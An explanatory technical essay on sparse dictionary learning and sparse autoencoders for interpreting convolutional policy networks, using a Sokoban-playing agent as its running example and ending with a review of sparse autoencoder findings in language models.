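# Sparse dictionary learning on convolutional policy networks

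## Convolutional policies, features and sparse dictionaries

A convolutional policy network is a neural network that takes in an image, or a game board treated as an image, and returns a score for each action the agent could take next. Between input and output it holds a grid of activation vectors, one list of numbers for each patch of the image or square of the board. These numbers have no preassigned meaning, so interpretability research tries to work out what they came to represent during training. Sparse dictionary learning, one of the tools for this, rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a larger learned set, in the hope that each direction represents one thing.

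### From a board to a move

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares inside a walled room. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent on levels of 10×10 squares with four boxes and four targets. The agent's dimensions serve as a running example here. Its input is a colour image with one pixel per square.

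A convolutional layer outputs a grid of height $H$ and width $W$ with $C$ channels. In the Sokoban network these are 10, 10 and 32, so one such grid holds 3,200 numbers. Fix a channel and you have a 10×10 map that you can lay over the board and look at. Fix a position, here one square, and you have a vector of 32 numbers that describes the square and its surroundings. In a plain convolutional layer the number for channel $c$ at position $p$ is

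$$y_{p,c} = \phi\Big(b_c + \sum_{\delta}\sum_{c'} w_{c,\delta,c'}\,x_{p+\delta,\,c'}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ runs over the offsets in a small window (nine of them for a 3×3 window), $c'$ runs over the incoming channels, $b_c$ is a constant, and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The weights $w$ do not depend on $p$. Channel 7 therefore performs the same computation at every square, and with 32 incoming channels it needs 9 × 32 = 288 weights on a board of any size. The Sokoban network uses a more elaborate, recurrent version of this layer. It has three of them, runs each three times per move and carries their state over to the next move.

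To get a single move from a grid of 100 positions, the network of Taufeeque and colleagues flattens the last grid into a list and feeds it to 256 hidden units, whose output goes to two separate linear layers. The first, the policy head, gives a score $s_a$ for each of the four directions of movement, and a softmax turns each score into a probability, $e^{s_a}/\sum_b e^{s_b}$. The second gives a single number, the value, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the value to judge whether a move turned out better than expected, but the value does not pick the move. Connecting the flattened list to the hidden units takes 3,200 × 256 = 819,200 weights, nearly two thirds of the network's 1.29 million parameters, and each of these weights applies to one channel at one square.

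### Features as directions

The term "feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" is too loose, since it treats a mixture such as "cat plus car" as no less a feature than "cat". "Any property that people understand" is too narrow, because a network may rely on a property nobody has a word for. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that it is slightly circular. For an agent, the term must cover any property of the input or of the agent's plan that the network represents, such as "this square is a target" or "a box will leave this square upwards at some later point".

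A feature is linear if the network represents it by a direction in activation space, with the length along that direction giving its strength. Two features present at once contribute $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$ to the activation vector. Only the representation has to be linear, so the feature itself can be a very complicated function of the board, as anything about a future push in Sokoban must be. Elhage and colleagues expect linear features to be common because each layer starts by taking weighted sums, which lets a later unit pick out a direction in a single step. The essay *Zoom In* makes the same claim about image networks and states that a direction is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. A single channel is the special case in which only one coefficient is nonzero.

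Some channels are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one describable thing, while others are polysemantic and respond to several. The standard example of polysemanticity, which Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* repeats, is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

One explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels. A 32-dimensional space has at most 32 mutually perpendicular directions, so a 33rd must overlap with at least one of the others. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. They gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the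 network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Its five directions have length one and are 72° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes these false readings and leaves the true feature at 0.69. If two features 144° apart are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero. The feature between them gets a reading of 0.62 and remains at 0.31, so the only active feature in the output is one that was absent from the input. A network can tolerate that error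 only if such coincidences are rare.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) restates the threshold in terms of the number of features a network represents. Their vectors can all be orthogonal if there are no more features than the width of the layer, but beyond that some must overlap. How far this applies to an agent has to be tested empirically. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from toy models to real networks, and whether features must overlap in 32 channels depends on how many separate things the game requires the agent to track at one square.

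### Why single channels come first

Suppose someone replaced the 32 channels with 32 mixtures of them. If the next operation is linear, its weights can undo the mixing and the network computes the same function as before, so no set of coordinates is special. If a nonlinearity acts on each channel separately, the result depends on the axes. For example, the ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues call the coordinate system in which such a nonlinearity acts a privileged basis, and list the neurons of convolutional networks as an example. They add that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with single units but does not guarantee it.

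The Sokoban agent has layers with and without a privileged basis. Its first two convolutions have no nonlinearity between or after them, so Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, see no privileged basis there and multiply those weights into the next layer's before interpreting them. The recurrent layers that follow apply their nonlinearities channel by channel, and the same researchers found individual channels there that represent a direction of movement.

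Experiments on much simpler networks support the general argument. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) compared autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input) that differed only in the activation function. One version applied tanh to each coordinate, and the other applied it to the length of the vector, leaving the direction unchanged. The two functions agree along the axes and differ in between. The representations tended to form discrete clusters around the special directions with the coordinatewise function, but stayed continuous with the other. An earlier study, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), rotated the basis that the activation function singles out, and Bird reports that the clusters moved with it. Both set-ups are deliberately minimal, so they establish a pull towards the axes but not its strength in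 a trained agent, where features may also have to share limited space.

Language models, by contrast, use transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, for each word or word fragment. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that the layers do this through full-rank linear maps. One could therefore transform the whole stream and adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, which would change the coordinates but not the model's behaviour. The architecture thus gives no reason to study any single coordinate on its own, so researchers have to find the interesting directions some other way.

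Trained transformers do not fully fit this account. In a model with 200 million parameters, the same researchers found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. They ruled out normalisation and number precision as causes and provisionally blamed Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a small language model with plain stochastic gradient descent, and the preference for particular coordinates disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained the Sokoban agent with Adam, so if its channels turn out to be good units, the nonlinearity may not be the only reason.

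### Sparse dictionaries

Where features line up with channels, looking at the channels is enough. Where they overlap, one needs a way to find directions that nobody knows in advance. Sparse dictionary learning takes a large collection of activation vectors and looks for a fixed set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the atoms, such that every vector $x$ in the collection satisfies

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with few non-zero } f_i.$$

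The atoms are the same for all vectors, while the coefficients $f_i$ change from one vector to the next. With 32 channels and a dictionary of 512 atoms, a target square from which a box is about to move up might be written as $2.1\,d_{17} + 0.8\,d_{203}$, with the other 510 coefficients at zero. When there are more atoms than channels, infinitely many combinations can give the same $x$, and only the sparsity requirement, which favors few active atoms, narrows the choice. Sparsity is also an assumption about the network, and a feature that is present at nearly every position fits it badly.

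*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) describes, for image classifiers, several older techniques that solve the same approximation problem under other restrictions. k-means clustering allows one atom per vector, with coefficient 1. Principal component analysis requires the atoms to be orthogonal, which rules out superposition. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in both atoms and coefficients, so parts can add up but not cancel. A sparse autoencoder uses a small network to compute the coefficients from $x$ and allows only a few of them to be non-zero at once.

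Sparse dictionary learning comes from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. Their cost function added the squared error of the rebuilt patch to a penalty that grows when activity spreads over many coefficients. For each patch, they first solved for the best coefficients and then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce this function. After about 400,000 presentations of 16×16-pixel patches from ten outdoor scenes, most of the 192 patterns had become small oriented stripes at various places and scales, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Principal components of such patches mostly do not resemble these stripes. Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images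 built from known components, and it recovered the components even where they overlapped. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covers the case of more patterns than effective input dimensions, as superposition would create inside a network.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stated explicitly that if a network stores sparse features in superposition, recovering them is a sparse dictionary learning problem. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features.

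### Four tests for a latent

Olshausen and Field could check their results against the known components of their artificial images, but no such reference exists for a trained agent. A dictionary can reconstruct the agent's activations almost perfectly and still consist of directions that no one can interpret. Each latent (a hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder together with its atom) therefore has to pass tests that do not depend on reconstruction quality.

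Precision and recall help test whether a latent tracks one thing. Suppose a latent is meant to stand for "a box will move up from this square". It fires on 200 squares in a test set, the description is true of 250, and 180 squares are in both groups. Precision is then 180/200 = 0.90, recall is 180/250 = 0.72, and the F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.80. Naming a latent from the examples on which it fires most strongly, as is common, does not measure either. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, are stricter. They choose a name on one set of episodes and call the latent monosemantic only if precision and recall stay above fixed thresholds on held-out episodes.

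In a network with a privileged basis, a latent with an excellent score may be little more than a copy of an existing channel. Comparing its score with the channel baseline, which is the score of the best single channel on the same test, helps show whether it is. For that reason, Taufeeque and colleagues scored latents, channels and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) against the same labels. Picking the best of 512 latents offers more chances of a lucky match than picking the best of 32 channels. Selecting on one set of data and scoring on another keeps lucky matches from inflating the scores.

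One test of a latent is whether changing it changes the agent's action as predicted, since a direction can carry information that the network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues ran this test on the Sokoban agent, using probes instead of latents. They trained one probe to predict which way the agent would next leave each square, and it reached an F1 score of 72.3%. They then added just enough of the probe's direction to the activations to raise its output to a chosen level, and counted how often the agent moved accordingly. The edit worked in 7.1% of cases on average, or 20.7% when any of the alternative directions counted as a success. With a probe for the movement of boxes, the same edit worked in 49.3% and 82.5% of cases on the same two measures. A large enough push in any direction can also disturb behaviour, so a fair test compares the edit with random ones of equal size, as Ahmed and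 colleagues do.

Researchers can test a dictionary atom by checking whether it reappears when they retrain the dictionary on the same agent, or when they retrain the agent from a new random start. An atom that disappears when only the dictionary is retrained is probably a product of the fitting procedure. If it survives that test but disappears when the agent is retrained, it may be real but specific to that agent. Both comparisons require matching units by what they respond to, because their numbering is arbitrary and channel 7 of one network need not correspond to channel 7 of another. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) labelled the channels of one Sokoban network by hand, then used an automatic labelling method and found the same kinds of channel in four other networks trained from different seeds.

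## Training a dictionary on one grid position at a time

To train a dictionary on a convolutional layer, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a single example. It can be the whole grid, which in the Sokoban agent is a list of 3,200 numbers, or one square, which has 32. Taufeeque and colleagues chose the single square. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, did the same for the chess network Leela Chess Zero and calls the resulting vectors "latent pixels".

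### From games to heatmaps

The researcher first runs the trained agent with its weights frozen and stores the activation grid of a chosen layer at each move. In the Sokoban network, each of the three recurrent layers has two grids of 32 channels, a hidden state that it passes on and a cell state that serves as its memory, so each square has 192 numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on the hidden state of each layer. A game of 100 moves gives each autoencoder 10,000 vectors of length 32.

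Many of these vectors are near copies of each other, because a Sokoban move changes at most three squares of the picture (the one the player leaves, the one the player enters, and the one that receives a pushed box) and neighbouring squares share much of their surroundings. The next step is therefore to sample some positions from each grid and shuffle the samples from many games together, so that each training batch is varied. Bricken and colleagues did the equivalent for text, taking 250 vectors from each of 40 million passages, shuffling them and using none twice. They list both oversampling of a passage and repeated passes over the data among the causes of dead latents, hidden units that almost never activate. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled ten positions per image from an image classifier and made about 500 passes over the shuffled sample, for a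 total of 5 billion training vectors. The autoencoder still produced interpretable latents despite this repetition, so it is unclear how strictly the advice against repeated passes applies outside text.

After training, the autoencoder runs on every square, including those that the sampling skipped. Each latent then has one value per square, which makes a 10×10 heatmap that you can lay over the board like a channel. If the dictionary has 256 latents and eight are active on each square, 800 of the 25,600 values in these heatmaps are non-zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation can replace the autoencoder without changing the other steps.

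### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be the activation vector at one position, with $n$ channels, and let the autoencoder have $m$ latents. In its standard form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_e$ determines what latent $i$ responds to, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is that latent's atom $d_i$. The vector $f$ holds the latents' nonnegative activations, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

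The autoencoder replaces Olshausen and Field's patch-by-patch search for coefficients with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which is faster but cruder. Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in the cruder method, because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot use. The network's next layer also does little more than multiply by a matrix and apply a cutoff. They let the encoder and decoder weights differ, and found that latents with similar atoms had encoder rows that pointed further apart than the atoms did. This reduces false readings like those produced by the pentagon of five features.

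Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce, on average over the sampled vectors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The L1 penalty is used in place of the number of active latents, which would be the preferred penalty but is unsuitable for gradient descent. Each latent adds 0 to that number when it is off and 1 when it is on, whatever the size of its activation, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

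The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of the latents. Suppose $x$ is 2 times an atom of length one, and only that atom's latent is active, with activation $f$. The loss is $(2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the activation is 1.8 instead of 2. Every isolated feature loses the same amount, $\lambda/2$, and any feature weaker than that disappears from the code. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) still listed this shrinkage among the things to improve.

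The L1 penalty as written also has a loophole. Halve every activation and double the length of every atom, and the reconstruction stays the same while the penalty drops by half. Repeat this often enough and the penalty is close to zero with just as many latents active as before. Poupart gives this as the reason for changing the loss in the chess autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues had closed the loophole by forcing every atom to have length one. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty:

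$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert_2 .$$

Lengthening an atom no longer lowers the sparsity penalty. Anthropic considers this the most important of its changes to the earlier recipe. After training, one can divide each atom by its length and multiply the matching encoder row and bias by that length. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the reconstruction does not change, and $f_i$ becomes the length of latent $i$'s contribution to it.

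The value of $\lambda$ means little by itself. Doubling all activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ enforces less sparsity. Anthropic rescales the data until the average vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, about 5.7 for 32 channels, and suggests $\lambda = 5$ as a default. Gorton adopted the corrected penalty and used values of $\lambda$ between 0.0000001 and 0.000005. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same method to image patches of 768 numbers each, averages the penalty over its 8,192 latents instead of summing it, which alone makes a given $\lambda$ 8,192 times weaker. To compare two dictionaries, one instead uses L0 (the average number of active latents per vector) and explained variance (1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the data). The aircraft dictionary reached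 an explained variance of 0.9978 on held-out images.

Some latents die during training because their input to the ReLU becomes negative for every vector. They then output zero, and because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs, their encoder rows receive no gradient that could revive them. Bricken and colleagues revived such latents at four fixed points in training. For each latent that had not fired for 12,500 steps, they drew a replacement vector from the inputs, favouring those that the autoencoder reconstructed worst. The replacement, scaled to length one, became the new atom, and a much shorter copy became the new encoder row, so that the revived latent would at first fire only weakly. With Anthropic's later set-up, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the team dropped the revival step. That set-up starts each encoder row as a copy of its atom and raises $\lambda$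 from zero over the first 5% of training. Anthropic did not test every change separately, so it is hard to say which of them reduced the number of dead latents.

### Fixing the number of active latents

Instead of penalising activity, one can cap it:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for the L1 penalty and avoids the shrinkage it causes. L0 is $k$, or less where the ReLU leaves fewer than $k$ positive values. The idea comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which kept the $k$ highest hidden activities of an otherwise linear autoencoder. On two sets of small images, the autoencoder's features gave better classification results than those from several established feature-learning methods.

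Taufeeque and colleagues used this variant for Sokoban. They tried $k$ = 4, 8, 12 and 16 with dictionaries of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 atoms, and selected autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance and had latents that looked interpretable on inspection. At $k$ = 16, the code is sparse only relative to the dictionary, because it replaces 32 channel values with 16 latent values and must also record which latents are active.

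The cap is also the same for every square, so a patch of floor that no longer matters to the game gets as many active latents as a square from which a box is about to move. If two latents are enough to describe the floor, the autoencoder can use the other six for small corrections to the reconstruction. Those six then fire on squares unrelated to what they usually represent. An L1 penalty lets the number of active latents vary from square to square, but it also shrinks their activations.

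On a grid, it also matters whether sparsity is enforced across the latents at each position or across the positions of each latent. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) used a convolutional autoencoder that enforces sparsity across the latents at each position, as the Sokoban dictionaries do. It also required every latent to be active at least once per batch, which is another way to prevent dead latents. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) instead keeps only each latent's strongest position in the image during training, and does not limit how many latents can be active at a position. This would suit Sokoban poorly, because a latent for "target" could be active at only one of the four targets on the board.

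### The same weights on every square

A per-position autoencoder is itself a small convolutional network. Write the encoder for latent $i$ at position $p$:

$$f_{p,i} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_i + \sum_{c} W_{i,c}\, x_{p,c}\Big)$$

This encoder is a 1×1 convolution, meaning a convolutional layer whose window covers only one position. The decoder has the same form without the ReLU. If you shift the grid by $s$ squares, the vector at $p - s$ moves to $p$, and its code moves with it unchanged. A box pattern that activates latent 17 in one corner of the grid therefore activates latent 17 in any other corner, so the researcher has to name the latent only once.

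An autoencoder on the flattened grid does not share latents across positions. It would have to learn "box at row 3, column 4" and "box at row 3, column 5" separately, so a single feature could need up to 64 latents, one for each square inside the outer wall. It would also need far more weights. With 32 channels and an eightfold expansion, the per-position autoencoder has 256 latents and 2 × 32 × 256 = 16,384 weights, excluding biases. The flattened grid has 3,200 inputs, so the same expansion gives 25,600 latents and 2 × 3,200 × 25,600 = 163,840,000 weights. That is 10,000 times as many, because there are 100 times as many inputs and 100 times as many latents, and it is about 127 times the size of the agent under study.

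The difference in arithmetic is smaller, because the per-position autoencoder has to run 100 times to cover a board. That takes about 1.6 million multiplications, compared with 164 million for the flattened version. But the per-position autoencoder also gets 100 training vectors from each board instead of one, and it can run on boards of other sizes, which the flattened version can't do because it needs exactly 3,200 inputs. This flexibility is of some use with this agent, since Taufeeque and colleagues got its convolutional part to solve a level of 13×17 squares after replacing the final fully connected part with probes.

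Atoms that cover a small window lie between the two extremes. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* learned atoms of this kind for handwritten digits, with a decoder that draws a patch 11 pixels wide for each active latent. On the Sokoban grid, encoder and decoder windows of 3×3 squares would need 9 × 16,384 = 147,456 weights, which is still a small number. But because the windows overlap, there are several ways to describe the same square, which makes a latent's heatmap harder to read.

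### When two features become one

The L1 penalty can favour a dictionary that merges separate features. Suppose one channel represents "box" and another "target", each with strength 1 when present. A square with a box on a target then has $x = (1,1)$. With the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the code is $f = (1,1)$, which has an L1 norm of 2. With the single atom $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one, the code is one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the L1 norm is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the square exactly, so the merged atom gives the lower loss. For $r$ features of equal strength on separate channels, the L1 norm with separate atoms is $\sqrt{r}$ times the norm with one merged atom. Under TopK, merging "box" and "target" uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

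Whether merging pays overall depends on how often the two features appear alone. On a square with only a box, $x = (1,0)$, the merged atom by itself can at best produce (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. So the separate atoms have to stay as well, and a dictionary much larger than the number of channels has room for all three. The encoder can tell the cases apart:

$$f_{\text{box}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad f_{\text{both}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big)$$

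On a square with both a box and a target, only the third latent is active, so the latent that seems to represent targets is inactive there. When a box covers one of the four targets, that latent's recall on the board is 75%, even though the network represents all four.

In Sokoban, "box on target" means that this part of the level is solved, so the agent may well use the merged latent. But the autoencoder merges frequent pairs whether or not the combination matters to the agent. It would also merge a pair that is common only because of how the levels were generated.

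The calculation shows which way the penalty pushes, but it cannot predict the outcome in a particular network. Gorton found one latent in the image classifier that responded to curves of two very different orientations, next to latents for each orientation alone. When Gorton raised the penalty, the combined latent became weaker and the two single ones stronger, the opposite of what the reasoning above suggests. One possible reason is that the two curves seldom occur at the same position, in which case a merged atom reduces the penalty only slightly. Training several dictionaries with different penalties and comparing them helps show whether a particular latent is a merger.

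### Spread-out features, borders and empty floor

A per-position autoencoder takes one vector at a time as input, but each vector already contains information about its surroundings because the convolutions have mixed it in. In the Sokoban agent, information also spreads by a faster route than convolution. At each step, the network takes the mean and maximum of every channel over the whole board, combines them linearly and feeds the result back in, so a fact about the whole board can reach every square. A latent for such a fact would be active on all 100 squares, and the L1 penalty would count it 100 times.

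Other information exists only in the grid as a whole. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the agent's value estimate. Probes that read the entire grid explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variance, depending on the layer, while probes that read single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%. Averaging the activations over the board before fitting the probe recovered nearly all of the difference. Their explanation is that the whole-board probe in effect counts the squares the agent will step on, which almost determines the remaining reward. A dictionary trained on single squares could contain a latent for "the agent will step here", but the value would then correspond to the number of squares where that latent is active, and no single latent would represent it. A sum over squares is easy to compute once someone suspects it, but if the network encoded something in the relation between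 two distant squares, neither square's activation vector would show it, so no latent would either.

The same problem arises within a single position when the autoencoder reads only some of the numbers there. The Sokoban dictionaries read 32 of the 192 numbers on each square. Gorton initially trained on one branch of a layer at a time, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch, but later found that many features spread across several.

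Information about a square is also not always stored at that square. Some of the Sokoban latents for targets are off by one square, horizontally or vertically, so their heatmaps are shifted copies of the true pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues allowed for these offsets when they scored the latents; otherwise, a nearly perfect target detector would have scored very poorly.

The border of the board causes a different distortion. A convolution that keeps the grid at its original size needs values from beyond the edge, which are usually set to zero. A 3×3 filter with all weights equal to 1, applied to a map that is 1 everywhere, outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. Each further layer carries the difference one square inward, so on a 10×10 board five layers are enough to reach the middle. The activations can therefore encode absolute position even though no weight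 depends on it.

Shifting the activation grid shifts the codes exactly, but because of padding, moving the objects on the board does not simply shift the activation grid. A latent may therefore come to represent a particular location. Poupart found one that fires mostly on the square a1, though padding may not be the cause. The causes are especially hard to separate in Sokoban because the 36 squares along the edge are always walls. A latent that fires on outer walls but not inner ones could be responding to the padding, or to the lack of floor on the far side of an outer wall. Levels of a different size would help, since they change where the border falls relative to the objects.

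Finally, most squares contain only wall or floor. A Sokoban board has four boxes, four targets and one player, so at most nine of its 100 squares hold anything else. If positions are sampled uniformly, at least 91% of the training vectors come from plain squares. If activations varied equally on all squares, an autoencoder that reconstructed the 91 plain squares perfectly and returned only the average vector on the other nine would still explain 91% of the variance, above the 90% threshold that Taufeeque and colleagues used. In practice, activations probably vary more on squares with objects, so those squares contribute more to the total variance. Even so, the reconstruction error is worth reporting separately for the squares that matter to the game.

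Gorton had the same problem with photographs, where most positions show background and produce weak activations. Gorton therefore sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activation. If the nine squares with objects had activation vectors five times as long as those of the other squares, this rule would raise their share of the sample from 9% to 33%. The rule assumes that strong activations are the interesting ones. It also changes the mix of squares, so a latent's firing rate and precision must be measured on a new, unweighted sample.

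### Scale and the layer before the output

Under squared error, a channel that varies ten times as much as another counts a hundred times as much in the loss, so the scale of each input channel affects which atoms the autoencoder learns. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, examined this effect for the readout, the final linear layer, which turns a hidden vector into scores for the actions. Such a layer stretches some directions more than others, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch is its condition number. At a condition number of 100, an error along the most stretched direction adds 10,000 times as much squared error to the scores as an equal error along the least stretched one.

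Xiao and Wilson generated artificial data with known factors. In the basic construction, each vector combines two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions. They then stretched the data as a readout would, trained TopK autoencoders, matched the learned atoms one to one with the true directions, and took the average cosine similarity as the recovery score. The score was 0.913 without stretching and fell to 0.855, 0.744, 0.633 and 0.506 at condition numbers of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Removing the stretch before training restored the score to 0.913 in every case, because the autoencoder then received the original data.

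The advantage depends on whether the autoencoder works in the coordinates in which the factors were originally sparse. In a separate experiment, again with a condition number of 100, recovery was 0.836 without the scaling and 0.503 with it when the factors came from the unscaled space. When Xiao and Wilson instead generated the factors in the scaled space, training on the scores as they stood gave 0.836, and removing the scaling lowered recovery to 0.482. Both versions of the data contained the same information, since one can convert each into the other without loss.

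Correcting the loss alone only partly offsets the stretch. In another comparison, with factors from the unscaled space, ordinary training on the scaled data reached 0.484. Reweighting the errors to cancel the stretch raised this to 0.628, and also removing the stretch from the input raised it to 0.818. When only the loss is corrected, the encoder still has to find its latents in the stretched input, which it did less well under this training budget.

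They also tried the correction on trained policies for a bargaining game and the card game Goofspiel. Removing the scaling raised the explained variance of the action scores from 0.880 to 0.914 for bargaining and from 0.765 to 0.864 for Goofspiel, although the result was slightly worse for one of the three Goofspiel policies. Nobody knows the true factors of these policies, so the gains show only better reconstruction. A further test on language models gives reason not to infer more. For each label, Xiao and Wilson compared the best single latent for detecting it with the best single raw coordinate of the autoencoder's input, which is the counterpart of the channel baseline. The raw coordinates did better on average in all 18 settings.

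These results all concern the vector just before the output, not convolutional grids. The Sokoban agent's last grid reaches the action scores only through 256 hidden units with a nonlinearity, so there is no single stretch to undo. The general difficulty still applies, because a researcher who trains on 32 channels must either keep the channels' scales or equalise them. The synthetic experiments suggest that either choice could be right, depending on where the features are sparse, which is what the dictionary is meant to discover in a trained agent.

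## What sparse autoencoders have shown in language models

Sparse autoencoders are best known for their use on language models. Papers from 2023 and 2024 reported latents that tracked a single describable concept more cleanly than the model's neurons did, and that changed the model's output when researchers raised or lowered their activations. Later work repeated these tests with stricter controls and confirmed only some of the claims. Researchers who train dictionaries on game-playing networks have adopted the method and expect similar results, so it matters to their work which claims held up.

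### The early claims

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, starting with latents whose descriptions a program could check. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The Arabic share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the latent barely fires to 98% in the upper part of its range. The latent does not fire on all Arabic text. In five examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the definite article, and another latent fired instead.

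They then intervened on the model. Setting the latent to zero made Arabic tokens less likely, and holding latents at a high value made the model generate text that fitted the latents' descriptions. The autoencoder's training does not use the model's output, so this agreement is evidence that the latents matter to what the model computes.

No single neuron matches the Arabic latent, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. To compare typical latents with typical neurons, one of the researchers scored a sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The scores were based on examples from the whole range of activation, because many neurons look monosemantic if you see only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and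 a 0 meant that the researcher doing the scoring could not form a hypothesis.

Latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on the model with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting latents each responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also trained a second transformer from a different random seed. The median latent had a counterpart in the second transformer with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in text prediction that the layer provides.

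At about the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that latents scored higher on an automated interpretability measure than directions found by several other methods. It was still unclear whether these results would hold in a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million in use.

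In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one latent in the smallest dictionary fires on errors in program code, such as a misspelled variable name, a division by zero or an invalid input. It responds to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to a misspelling in English prose. On correct code, fixing the latent at three times its maximum value made the model produce an error message. On faulty code, fixing it at minus five times the maximum made the model predict the output that the code would have given without the bug. For 82% of a random sample of latents from the same dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most of the sampled latents were not copies of neurons.

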